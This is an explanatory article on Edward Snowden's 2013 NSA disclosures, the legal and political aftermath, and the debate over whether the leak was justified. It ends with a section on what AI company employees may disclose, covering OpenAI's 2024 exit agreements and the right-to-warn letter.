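# Edward Snowden's 2013 NSA disclosures and the ethics of leaking from AI labs

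## What did Snowden disclose in 2013, and what followed?

Edward Snowden is an American former intelligence contractor who in 2013 gave journalists thousands of classified documents about the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications. The documents showed that the NSA was collecting records of most Americans' telephone calls and obtaining foreigners' emails and messages from large US internet companies. The disclosure was a leak, used here as a neutral term for any unauthorized disclosure of non-public information to outsiders. A federal appeals court ruled the telephone program unlawful in 2015, and Congress ended it the same year. The Justice Department charged Snowden with three crimes, and he has lived in Russia since June 2013. Opinion on him is still divided, and people debating what AI company employees may disclose often cite his case.

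Snowden was 29 and working in Hawaii for Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm with NSA contracts. He had earlier worked for the CIA and then for Dell, also as an NSA contractor. Much of his work was systems administration, which gave him access to far more material than an analyst needs for any one assignment. The number of files he copied is still disputed.

In December 2012 Snowden wrote anonymously to Glenn Greenwald, a columnist at *The Guardian*, who put off installing the encryption software Snowden asked for. Snowden then turned to the documentary filmmaker Laura Poitras, who brought in Barton Gellman, a reporter writing for *The Washington Post*. In May 2013 Snowden flew to Hong Kong, where Greenwald, Poitras and the *Guardian* reporter Ewen MacAskill met him in a hotel. *The Guardian* published its first article on the disclosures on June 5, and Snowden revealed his name on June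 9.

Snowden published none of the documents himself. He said journalists should judge which ones the public needed to see, and the newspapers consulted officials about possible harm before printing. But Gellman wrote that Snowden had first asked the *Post* to guarantee that it would publish an entire 41-slide presentation within 72 hours. The *Post* refused and initially printed four slides.

### The telephone records program

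The first *Guardian* article reproduced a secret court order to a Verizon subsidiary. The fullest official account of the program behind the order is the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a bipartisan, five-member executive branch agency. The board received classified briefings for its study.

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the counterterrorism law of 2001, let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. About every ninety days, FBI officials signed an application to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the surveillance court), which sits in secret and then heard only the government's side. The court issued one order setting the rules and a separate order to each telephone company. The company then had to send the NSA its new call records every day and could not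 disclose that it was doing so. These records were metadata, meaning data about a communication and not its content. They included the numbers involved, the date and time, and the duration, but no names, and the companies removed cell-tower locations before sending them. Most of the calls were entirely within the United States. The NSA kept the records for up to five years.

To search this bulk collection, analysts had to start with a "seed", usually a telephone number, and one of 22 NSA officials had to find specific grounds for suspecting that the seed was associated with a terrorist organization. The surveillance court set this standard but did not review individual seeds. The software then returned the numbers that had been in contact with the seed, the numbers in contact with those, and the numbers one step further out. Each step of this "contact chaining" could multiply the count of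 numbers returned, which explains much of the alarm over metadata.

Suppose each person has 40 contacts and no two people share any. One step from the seed reaches 40 people. Two steps reach 40 + 1,600 = 1,640, and three steps reach 40 + 1,600 + 64,000 = 65,640. PCLOB assumed 75 contacts each, which brings in over 420,000 telephone numbers at the third step, all from a single suspect. The NSA used about 300 seeds in 2012. On the same assumptions, their results would cover more than 120 million numbers. Real contacts overlap, which lowers the count, while a number that thousands of strangers dial raises it. (NSA technicians could strip out such high-volume numbers.)

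From late 2012 the surveillance court also allowed the NSA to run these searches automatically and pool the results in what it called the "corporate store". Analysts could search this pool for foreign intelligence purposes using terms that had never passed the suspicion test. The test therefore applied only to the starting number, and nearly everyone whose records became searchable was under no suspicion. The records did not include what was said, but they could still reveal private matters, such as a call to a suicide hotline or a divorce lawyer.

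### PRISM and the other disclosures

PRISM, which the *Post* and *The Guardian* revealed on June 6, collects the content of communications. Its legal basis is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008 to cover foreigners reasonably believed to be outside the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) describes how this surveillance is authorized. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification with procedures for choosing targets, limiting what agencies keep, and searching the results. The surveillance court reviews those procedures and can approve them for up to a year. The government can then direct companies to assist. The main difference from an ordinary FISA order is that no judge approves the individual targets.

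The *Post*'s first story reported that the NSA and FBI were tapping directly into the central servers of nine internet companies. One leaked slide referred to collection "directly from the servers", but the companies denied giving such access, and the *Post* soon softened its wording. Later official accounts describe a narrower mechanism, in which the government sends a company an identifier, such as an email address, and the company must hand over that account's communications. The slide's phrase makes sense as a contrast with "upstream" collection, also under Section 702, in which the NSA takes communications from the cables and switches of the internet's backbone. Officials use the name PRISM for an internal system or database, but the press applied it to the program, which is still known by that name.

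The Office of the Director of National Intelligence estimated that Section 702 surveillance had 89,138 targets in 2013 and 349,823 in 2025. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites the 2025 figure. When a target writes to an American, the NSA gets both sides of the exchange, and the FBI can search the stored results for Americans' messages without a warrant.

Further stories ran for months. They reported that GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, tapped fiber-optic cables and that the NSA worked to weaken commercial encryption. They also covered spying on European Union offices and the interception of traffic between the overseas data centers of Google and Yahoo. Most of these programs had other legal bases, and the American reforms that followed barely affected them.

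*On the Bulk Collection of Tangible Things* (2014) notes that the press had reported bulk collection of telephone records years before Snowden's leak, and that people had sued over it. The leak added documents the government could not plausibly disown, and officials soon confirmed both programs. In August 2013 a surveillance court judge issued the first opinion explaining why Section 215 allowed the telephone program, which the court had been approving since May 2006.

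### What the official reviews found

President Obama appointed a Review Group in August 2013. Its five members included Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official, and Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA. In December, the group's report, *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (Clarke, Morell and colleagues, 2013), advised Congress to end the government's storage of bulk telephone metadata. Telephone companies or another private party would hold the records, and the government would query them when national security required it. The group based its advice on risks to public trust, privacy and civil liberty, not on a finding that the program was illegal. It also concluded that the program was "not essential to preventing attacks", as Ross (2013) reported for ABC News.

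PCLOB took on the legal question in January 2014. By a majority of three to two, PCLOB found that Section 215 did not authorize the program, for four reasons:

- The records had no connection to any specific FBI investigation when the NSA collected them.
- Records of practically every call in the country could not all be "relevant" to an investigation unless the word lost its limits.
- The statute did not provide for orders that made companies hand over new records every day as they were generated.
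- The statute allowed the FBI to obtain records, and the NSA was the agency receiving them.

The majority also found a violation of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which restricts what telephone companies may give the government. It raised concerns under the First and Fourth Amendments but did not declare the program unconstitutional. It found that officials had sometimes broken the court's rules, but attributed this to technical complexity and found no bad faith or deliberate misuse.

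PCLOB based its counterterrorism findings on case files. After the leak, the intelligence agencies had compiled a list of 54 successes for the two programs. The board examined the twelve that involved telephone records. In five cases the records had helped to show that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts, and in seven they had added or confirmed details, nearly always ones the FBI had obtained by other means. Some cases counted in more than one category. The board wrote that it had "not identified a single instance" in which the telephone records program had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States.

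The best-known example had been the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway, which the NSA discovered by monitoring the email of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan. The telephone records contributed one previously unknown number for a conspirator the FBI had already identified.

Two members dissented. FCW's *Review board to Obama* (2014) reported that they defended the program as important to national security, and PCLOB later said they opposed ending it before an adequate alternative existed. Morell also qualified the Review Group's verdict within days. The Center for Security Policy's *A Critique of the Recommendations*, a hostile reply from a hawkish think tank, quotes his op-ed arguing that the program "would likely have prevented 9/11" had it existed in time. PCLOB's finding is stronger evidence than this conjecture about a single case, because it covers what the program did over seven years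 and draws on examples the government chose. The finding doesn't rule out that a rarely useful tool could one day matter a great deal.

The same board judged Section 702 much more favorably in July 2014. It found the core of that program lawful and valuable but had reservations about some features, including searches for Americans' communications. Any claim that the official reviews vindicate or refute Snowden therefore needs to specify the program.

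### Courts and Congress

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued six days after the first article. Earlier challengers of NSA surveillance had failed because they could not prove that they had been surveilled; the Supreme Court had thrown out a challenge to Section 702 on that ground in February 2013. The ACLU could use the leaked order as proof because it was a customer of the Verizon subsidiary named in the order.

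In *ACLU v. Clapper*, decided in May 2015, the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that Section 215 did not authorize the bulk program. The judges ruled that "relevant" did not cover a store of everyone's records that might prove useful in some future inquiry. They did not decide whether the program was constitutional. The court vacated the dismissal of the suit but did not order the NSA to stop, because Congress was already debating the law.

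In June 2015, within a month, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned bulk collection under Section 215 and left the records with the telephone companies, much as the Review Group had proposed. The government needed a court order based on a specific search term, and could follow a chain of calls for two steps instead of three. Both reviews had also recommended that someone argue for privacy before the surveillance court. Congress settled for a panel of outside lawyers whom the judges may call on in important cases. The bulk program shut down at the end of November 2015.

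The program that replaced it, which was limited to two steps, collected 434 million records in 2018 under fourteen court orders, according to PCLOB. The records, some of them duplicates, covered more than 19 million telephone numbers. That averages over a million numbers per order, compared with 1,640 in the simple example, although one order can cover several starting numbers. At the second step, PCLOB noted, the NSA was collecting records of calls in which neither party was under suspicion. The NSA abandoned this smaller program in 2019 after repeated technical errors, and the program's legal authority lapsed in March 2020.

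That September, another appeals court ruled on the original program in *United States v. Moalin*. By PCLOB's count, this was the one case in which the telephone records had arguably helped to identify an unknown terrorism suspect. In 2007 the NSA had told the FBI of an indirect link between a Somali number it was tracking and a number in San Diego. The San Diego user was Basaaly Moalin, whom the FBI had investigated before. In 2013 a jury convicted him and three others of sending money to the militant group al-Shabaab. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions but held that the bulk collection had violated FISA. It said the collection may well have been unconstitutional too, but did not decide this because it found that the metadata had not tainted the trial evidence. The court also held that prosecutors must notify defendants when they intend to use evidence derived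 from foreign intelligence surveillance.

In Europe, the disclosures affected trade. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to Ireland's data protection regulator in June 2013 that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where the NSA could obtain it. In October 2015, the EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour, the arrangement thousands of companies used to transfer personal data to the United States. The court held that the European Commission had never properly established that US law offered protection essentially equivalent to Europe's. It added that laws that give authorities generalized access to the content of communications violate the essence of the right to privacy. The judges made no findings of their own about how PRISM worked.

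In July 2020 the court struck down the successor arrangement, Privacy Shield, and this time it examined the American rules. It held that they did not limit surveillance under Section 702 to what was strictly necessary, and that Europeans had no effective remedy in US courts. Companies could still transfer data under standard contracts if they checked whether the data would be safe at its destination. A third arrangement followed in 2023, and the EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025.

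### Section 702 in 2026

Congress renewed Section 702 three times, most recently in April 2024 for only two years. When that term ran out in April 2026, lawmakers could not agree on another long renewal and postponed the deadline to June 12. A procedural vote failed in the Senate on June 5, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats, as CBS News reported in *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). Six days later the House rejected a short extension, and the authority lapsed for the first time since 2008.

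Accounts of the cause differ. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) traces the collapse of Democratic support to President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a loyalist from the mortgage industry, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. The privacy group EPIC (2026) blamed Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on reforms.

Surveillance continued because the surveillance court had approved a new certification in March, and existing orders stay in force until they expire. Collection can therefore run until March 17, 2027. After that, according to the Congressional Research Service, the government would generally need an individual court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

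Supporters of the program want to restore it before Democrats take control of Congress in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill. More than 25 civil society groups object and want agencies to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' communications. By its own count, the FBI has already cut such searches from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. As of mid-November, lawmakers had not decided whether the defense bill would include the renewal.

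### The charges and the exile

Federal prosecutors filed a criminal complaint against Snowden on June 14, 2013, and unsealed it a week later. They charged him with theft of government property, unauthorized communication of national defense information, and willful communication of classified communications intelligence to an unauthorized person. The last two charges fall under the Espionage Act, and each of the three carried up to ten years in prison.

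The United States asked Hong Kong to arrest Snowden. The Hong Kong government replied that the request did not meet its legal requirements, and let him board a flight to Moscow on June 23. The State Department had just revoked his passport. Snowden says he meant to travel on to Latin America, but he spent more than five weeks in the transit zone of Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport, until Russia granted him temporary asylum on August 1. Russia later gave him residence permits, then permanent residency in 2020. President Putin made him a citizen in September 2022, and Russia's constitution forbids extraditing citizens.

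The US government has also won a civil case against him. A federal court ruled in 2019 that he had broken his secrecy agreements by publishing his memoir, *Permanent Record*, and giving paid speeches without submitting the material for official review. In 2020 the court awarded the government more than $5 million of his earnings.

The criminal charges against Snowden are still pending in late 2026. If he returned to the United States, he would face trial under a statute that would not let him argue to a jury that the disclosures served the public. His supporters therefore hope for a pardon. Obama declined to consider one while Snowden stayed out of court. Trump, who had once called for Snowden's execution, said in August 2020 that he would "take a look", but left office the following January without acting. Trump has granted clemency many times in his second term, including 63 pardons and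 commutations on December 3, 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump issues more than 60 pardons and commutations* (2026), but there has been no news of a pardon for Snowden.

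## Was Snowden's leak justified?

Writers on the ethics of leaking disagree about Snowden, but their criteria overlap. Most ask how serious the exposed wrong was, whether the leaker tried internal channels or had good reason to think they would fail, whether the leaker disclosed only what the public needed, and whether the leaker accepted accountability. The case for Snowden is strongest for the telephone records program and much weaker for the other material he took, some of which described ordinary foreign espionage.

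A leak of state secrets needs a justification even when the leaker means well. In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, the philosopher Candice Delmas (2015) bases this on how democracies divide power. Citizens decide together, through elections and laws, who may exercise which powers, including the power to decide what stays secret. An official who leaks makes that decision alone. Delmas calls this "political vigilantism" and considers it wrong unless something outweighs it.

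### How serious was the wrong?

In Delmas's view, the duty to respect official secrecy gives way when a government hides serious wrongdoing or a policy that the public ought to know about and debate, even if the policy is legal. This matters for Snowden because the rulings against the telephone program came after the leak. By June 2013 the surveillance court had been approving the program for seven years, and Snowden could not have known that other judges would disagree.

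Officials had also misled the public about the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had warned since 2011 that the government was relying on a secret interpretation of the Patriot Act, but secrecy rules kept him from explaining it. At a public hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir" and then "not wittingly", a denial that left voters little chance to debate the program.

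In *Against Moral Absolutism* (2015), the political theorist Rahul Sagar concludes that the leak was unjustified. He considers communications surveillance legitimate in a democracy, and argues that citizens may authorize their government to keep secrets when this serves a public purpose. He thinks fears about surveillance's effects on dissent are exaggerated, noting that surveillance of the civil rights movement did not save segregation. He also argues that outsiders have no real basis for calling the surveillance court a rubber stamp, because its high approval rate may reflect threats that only insiders know about. In his view, Snowden and Greenwald treated privacy and transparency as values that override all others, and so disregarded the procedures of a constitutional democracy.

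Part of this argument is that the programs were effective. Sagar cites official findings that NSA programs contributed to more than fifty counterterrorism investigations. But PCLOB had found that the telephone records made no concrete difference against threats to the United States, so the argument is much stronger for PRISM than for the telephone program. Sagar also concedes that secrecy makes it hard for citizens, legislators and judges to tell whether officials are balancing security and privacy properly. If so, a leak may be one of the few ways the public can find out. William Scheuerman (2015), another political theorist, replied to Sagar that US officials were the ones who had acted irresponsibly.

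Wrongdoing was less obvious in other programs Snowden disclosed, including PRISM, which PCLOB largely approved. Sagar notes that Greenwald himself called spying on allied leaders "unremarkable", since states have done it for centuries. Foreigners whose messages the NSA collected may reasonably disagree, but a leaker who appeals to the rights of American voters has a weaker case for exposing operations abroad.

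### Would internal channels have worked?

Snowden told the European Parliament in March 2014 that he had reported his concerns to more than ten officials. The NSA denied this. That May, officials published the one relevant email they said they had found. Snowden had sent it to the agency's lawyers in April 2013, after he had begun copying files, to ask whether a training course was right to rank executive orders equally with statutes. A lawyer replied that an executive order cannot override a statute, and Snowden did not write back.

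The most detailed official account is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor* (2016), which members of both parties adopted unanimously after a two-year inquiry. The committee found no evidence that Snowden had raised concerns about the legality or morality of surveillance with any official. To avoid disturbing a possible prosecution, its staff did not interview Snowden or his co-workers, but spoke to intelligence personnel who had read reports of interviews with the co-workers. This evidence is second-hand, and spoken complaints may leave no record. But Delmas, who defends the leak, writes that Snowden did not try to go up the chain of command.

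The committee portrayed Snowden as a disgruntled employee and noted that managers had reprimanded him two weeks before he began mass downloads in July 2012. Snowden has called Clapper's testimony his "breaking point", but by then he had been downloading for eight months and had already written to Greenwald. This weakens his account of his motives, but his motives don't change what the documents revealed.

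Delmas does not require a leaker to try channels that would probably fail. One reason to expect failure was that contractors had little legal protection against reprisals. The main whistleblower statutes for federal employees excluded intelligence workers. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 let contractors take classified complaints to the congressional intelligence committees, but the House committee conceded that the act "does not explicitly prohibit reprisals". The committee instead cited a Defense Department regulation that told senior leaders to ensure that nobody suffered for reporting questionable intelligence activities. It also cited a statute that protected defense contractors who reported violations of law related to a contract, although amendments that took effect in July 2013 excluded intelligence contractors. In the spring of 2013, Snowden could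 therefore have lawfully complained to Congress, but he would have had little legal recourse if his employer had dismissed him for it.

Snowden also knew what had happened to Thomas Drake. Drake, a senior NSA executive, objected to the agency's domestic surveillance after 2001 and complained to his superiors, the inspectors general of the NSA and the Defense Department, and both congressional intelligence committees. Several years later he gave a newspaper reporter information he said was unclassified. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010, dropped those charges just before trial in 2011, and accepted a guilty plea to a misdemeanor. By then, his legal fees had ruined him financially.

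Drake's case alone does not prove that the internal channels were dangerous, because he had also gone to the press. But John Crane, a senior investigator in the Pentagon inspector general's office from 2004 to 2013, alleged that the office had passed Drake's name to criminal investigators and destroyed evidence that would have helped his defense, as Shen reported in *Edward Snowden Might Have Had No Choice but to Leak* (2016). Crane went public only in 2016, so his account could not have influenced Snowden. If true, it undercuts the 2014 claim by George Ellard, the NSA's inspector general, that Snowden "could have come to me". Delmas adds that the FBI harassed three other NSA employees who had complained internally.

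Even with perfect protection, Snowden would have been complaining to people who already knew. The government had briefed the intelligence committees on the telephone program, and the surveillance court had approved it. Wyden's experience suggests that even a sympathetic legislator could do little without breaking secrecy himself. *Snowden Aftermath*, an essay from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that the later reforms were a tacit admission that closed-door oversight had failed, and criticizes the House committee for ignoring its own part in that failure. The argument that internal complaints were futile is therefore a good one for the telephone program, where the main complaint was that the public didn't know. It does not apply to files about foreign operations that no internal reviewer would have considered improper.

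### Did Snowden disclose only what the public needed?

Arguments about the size of the leak often confuse three different quantities:

- **Documents taken.** The House committee put these at about 1.5 million, from an internal NSA network and a top-secret network shared across the intelligence agencies.
- **Documents given to journalists.** No reliable public count exists. The committee described a group of unpublished documents that the agencies assessed to be in the hands of the media, but censors removed the number.
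- **Documents published.** By August 2016, news organizations had published or referred to less than a tenth of one percent of the committee's total, or fewer than 1,500 documents.

In The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report*, Gellman disputes the first figure. He points out that senior intelligence officials had said they could only surmise the number. Keith Alexander, then director of the NSA, said the agency could count only what Snowden had touched and might have downloaded. The true figure may be much lower.

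Still, it was probably far more than one person could vet. Snowden said in June 2013 that he had carefully evaluated every document he disclosed. At one document a minute, day and night, 1.5 million would take nearly three years to read, and he left Hawaii ten months after the mass downloads began. He could have read a much smaller selection for the journalists, but the committee also found that the "vast majority" of what he took had nothing to do with electronic surveillance, privacy or civil liberties. If that is right, he took a large risk with files he did not need for his stated purpose.

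Bruce Schneier, a security expert who helped *The Guardian* interpret the documents in 2013, recalls in *Snowden Ten Years Later* (2023) that the reporters carefully redacted what they published and had no intention of releasing the files that could do great harm. They were much less careful about keeping the files secure. Schneier printed top-secret documents in a hotel lobby and once left an unencrypted drive of them in his room. He was "sure" that several major governments had copied everything Greenwald held. That is a guess, but if it is right, the leak could have done harm beyond what the published documents did.

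#### The evidence of harm

The House committee wrote that Snowden had caused "tremendous damage" to national security, including the loss of intelligence sources that had saved American lives. It expected repairs to eventually cost billions of dollars. The Defense Department had examined all 1.5 million documents and identified 13 high-risk issues, eight of which concerned military capabilities. The committee warned that American troops would be at greater risk in a future conflict if Russia or China had the documents. It asserted that Snowden had been in contact with Russian intelligence since reaching Moscow, and quoted a Russian legislator as saying that he "did share intelligence". Snowden denies giving documents to Russia.

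Outsiders cannot check most of these claims. The committee released a three-page summary in September 2016 and a redacted version of the full review that December, but nearly all the specific examples of damage are still secret. The military finding depends on whether a foreign government obtained the files, which the public version does not establish. The intelligence agencies had assessed only the documents that appeared in the media, and the committee complained that they had no plans to assess the rest. The committee's claim of great damage could be correct, but the public evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence against the telephone program.

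Before the full review came out, Gellman attacked the summary as dishonest and one-sided. The committee had said that Snowden never earned a high school equivalency diploma, but Gellman had seen state records showing that he passed the test in 2004, scoring 3550 when he needed 2250. The committee had also said that Snowden left Army training because of shin splints, while Army paperwork recorded stress fractures in both legs. Gellman conceded one of the alleged lies, a false story about epilepsy treatment that Snowden told his supervisor before flying to Hong Kong. In a footnote to the full review, the committee acknowledged the claim about the diploma but noted that Snowden had written in 2006 that he didn't have one.

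These mistakes damage the committee's credibility on Snowden's character but do not refute its claims about military secrets. Gellman, who had a stake in the matter because he received the files, accepts that the leak did some harm. His more useful objection is about what counts as harm. After he reported that the NSA was intercepting traffic between the data centers of Google and Yahoo, the companies encrypted those links, and the NSA probably had to go back to requesting data through legal process. An intelligence agency would record this as a lost capability, while a critic of the program would call it a reform.

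Greenwald defended Snowden more broadly, arguing that he never published a document himself and that news organizations were responsible for whatever they printed. The Federation of American Scientists essay replies that, by this reasoning, Snowden would not be a whistleblower either, since the journalists exposed everything. It holds him responsible for the foreseeable consequences of handing over the files. That seems right, and it means he deserves some credit for choosing careful newspapers, which is why Delmas considers his handling of the disclosure "quite exemplary."

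Snowden did not always choose recipients carefully. In *Just and Unjust Leaks* (2018), the political theorist Michael Walzer approves of his giving material to *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post*, but faults him for telling the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, about NSA hacking of computers in Hong Kong and mainland China. Walzer writes that Snowden had no reason to think the paper was committed to democratic decision-making in the United States. Together with the deadline Snowden tried to set for *The Washington Post*, this disclosure counts against the claim that he left every judgment to responsible editors.

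### Did Snowden accept accountability?

Unlike most leakers, Snowden revealed his name within days of the first article and explained his reasons. But he left the country before publication and has never stood trial. Adam Schiff, then the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, drew the usual contrast with civil disobedience in *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016), saying that people who engage in it "are willing to stay and face the consequences".

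This idea owes much to the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1971 defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law, usually aimed at changing a law or policy. He held that people who break a law this way show fidelity to law in general by acting openly and accepting the legal consequences. Accepting the consequences also shows that a leaker is sincere, and the requirement to do so discourages people who are less sure of their case.

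Scheuerman argues in *What Edward Snowden can teach theorists of conscientious law-breaking* that Snowden belongs in this tradition. He writes that such lawbreaking should rest on legal as well as moral and political claims, and that Snowden made legal ones. Scheuerman does not think fidelity to law obliges anyone to accept proceedings that are secret, arbitrary or unduly brutal. He argues that submitting to them may even make a person complicit in the state's attack on the rule of law. In *Civil disobedience for an age of total surveillance* (2014), he urged the Obama administration to show clemency because no independent global court existed in which Snowden could defend his claims.

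In *The Civil Disobedience of Edward Snowden* (2016), the philosopher Kimberley Brownlee also concludes that the leak was civil disobedience, but by a different argument. Snowden doesn't meet Rawls's definition because he gave the authorities no advance notice and fled punishment, even if his trial would probably have been unfair. Brownlee rejects that definition because advance notice would have let officials stop the leak, and because people may accept punishment for tactical reasons rather than out of respect for law. She defines civil disobedience as a constrained, conscientious and communicative breach of law by someone who opposes a law or policy and wants lasting change. Snowden qualifies because he identified himself, explained his purpose and risked punishment. Brownlee also considers the leak morally justified because Snowden put his responsibility for protecting privacy ahead of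 formal rules and made great personal sacrifices to do so.

The debate over whether the leak was civil disobedience is partly about how to define the term. Delmas instead asks what a justified leak requires, and concludes that the leaker need not accept punishment. Willingness to be punished can show sincerity, but so can going into exile. She thinks Snowden could have justifiably remained anonymous, given how the government had treated earlier NSA whistleblowers. Overall, she finds it reasonable to say that he met her conditions for a justified leak.

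Sagar is stricter. In an earlier book he required leakers to identify themselves and face the consequences as proof of good faith, according to the summary in Naughton's *When are leaks legitimate?*

Walzer also thinks leakers should be punished, but less severely the more serious the wrong they exposed. By his conditions for civil disobedience, Snowden did well on acting under his own name, badly on raising the matter with superiors first, and had a mixed record on choosing recipients. Walzer gives no overall verdict on the leak. He thinks only a leaker's fellow citizens can give one, after the fact, and that there is no verdict if they remain divided.

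### The Espionage Act and a public-interest defense

Under current law, a trial would not examine Snowden's reasons for leaking, although the demand that he stand trial assumes it would. Both Espionage Act charges against him require prosecutors to prove that he acted "willfully", which means roughly that he knew the conduct was unlawful, not that he wished to harm the country. Since neither provision makes an exception for disclosures that benefit the public, a judge can exclude evidence of the benefit as irrelevant. At the 1973 trial of Daniel Ellsberg, for example, who had leaked a secret history of the Vietnam War known as the Pentagon Papers, his lawyer asked him why he had copied them. The prosecutor objected, and the judge did not let Ellsberg answer.

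Snowden has said he would come home if he could raise a public-interest defense, which would let a leaker argue in court that the disclosure served the public. Without one, the jury would mainly decide whether he handed over the documents, which he admits, and his reasons could matter only at sentencing. His refusal to return is therefore weak evidence that he is unwilling to let others judge what he did. But by staying away, he has avoided a penalty that, in Walzer's view, even justified leakers should usually accept.

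Thoelecke (2026), in *The Public Interest Defense*, builds on a proposal by the Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler. Under Benkler's test, leakers would have to show three things:

- They reasonably saw the exposed conduct as illegal, or as systemic error, incompetence or malfeasance.
- They used reasonable means to limit the harm.
- They chose a channel reasonably aimed at informing the public.

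The government could then defeat the defense only with clear and convincing evidence that the harm was specific, imminent and substantial, and outweighed the benefits the leaker could reasonably have expected. Benkler would presume that disclosures about certain subjects were reasonable, including surveillance abuses and secret laws on national security. In other cases, a judge would decide whether the disclosure was reasonable, and could consider whether courts or Congress had acted on it.

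Thoelecke would also require leakers to exhaust internal channels first or show that these would have been futile. If Snowden were tried under this rule, the dispute over Drake and the contractor protections would be central. He would have a strong defense for leaking the order to the Verizon subsidiary, because it revealed a program that Congress later ended. Leaking the files on foreign operations would be much harder to defend, and prosecutors would finally have to present evidence of the damage they allege.

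Thoelecke thinks reform is unlikely. A 2022 bill in Congress would have required prosecutors to prove an intent to harm the United States or help a foreign government, but not when the defendant had a security clearance and had signed a nondisclosure agreement, so it would not have helped someone in Snowden's position.

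## What may AI lab employees disclose, and to whom?

Employees of AI labs can usually take safety concerns to their managers and to government authorities, but they have much less protection if they go to the press. They are also better protected when they report illegal conduct than when they report a danger that breaks no law. Whistleblower statutes typically forbid retaliation for certain "protected disclosures", and most of these statutes focus on illegal conduct. An engineer who believes that a new model could help someone build a biological weapon may have no violation to report.

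Trade secret law has a similar limit. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Some statutes also protect reports of dangers to public health. Iskander Haykel, an analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, doubts that these would clearly cover less familiar risks, such as AI systems that are very good at persuasion, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

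Proposals for a "right to warn" are meant to close this gap by leaving AI company employees free to raise risk-related concerns with boards, regulators, independent experts and, as a last resort, the public. The idea became prominent in June 2024, just after a dispute over the agreements that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, made departing employees sign.

### The OpenAI exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from ever criticizing the company. She wrote that even acknowledging the agreement existed would violate it. People who refused to sign, or who later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many, that equity was likely worth millions of dollars.

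A non-disclosure clause protects confidential information, but most of the anger was about OpenAI's non-disparagement clause. Such a clause can forbid true criticism based entirely on public facts, so OpenAI could not defend it as protecting trade secrets.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized and said he had not known about the equity terms. Documents leaked to Vox then showed that he and other executives had signed papers containing them, Gizmodo reported. On May 23 OpenAI told former employees that it had never canceled anyone's vested equity and never would. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company removed the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and released former employees from it unless the promise was mutual. Anthropic also dropped such terms from its standard agreements and said it would not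 enforce old ones against employees who raised safety concerns, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies.

The non-disclosure terms caused a second dispute. In July 2024 anonymous whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, to investigate whether OpenAI had illegally restricted its workers (Associated Press, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, ABC News). SEC rules bar companies from impeding reports to the agency, even through contracts they never enforce. In their letter, the whistleblowers alleged at least four violations, according to Whistleblower Network News. One complaint was that employees appeared to need the company's permission before going to regulators. OpenAI replied that it had never tried to bar such reports.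 Senator Charles Grassley (2024) asked Altman in an August 1 letter how many employees had requested permission since 2023 and whether OpenAI had granted it.

### The right-to-warn letter

Thirteen current and former AI company employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on June 4, 2024. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

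The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and the quality of their safeguards, but have only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell civil society. Until effective government oversight exists, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. The letter asked companies to accept four principles:

1. They will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
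2. They will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise.
3. They will support open criticism and let employees raise concerns with the public and with those same bodies, as long as employees protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. They will not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

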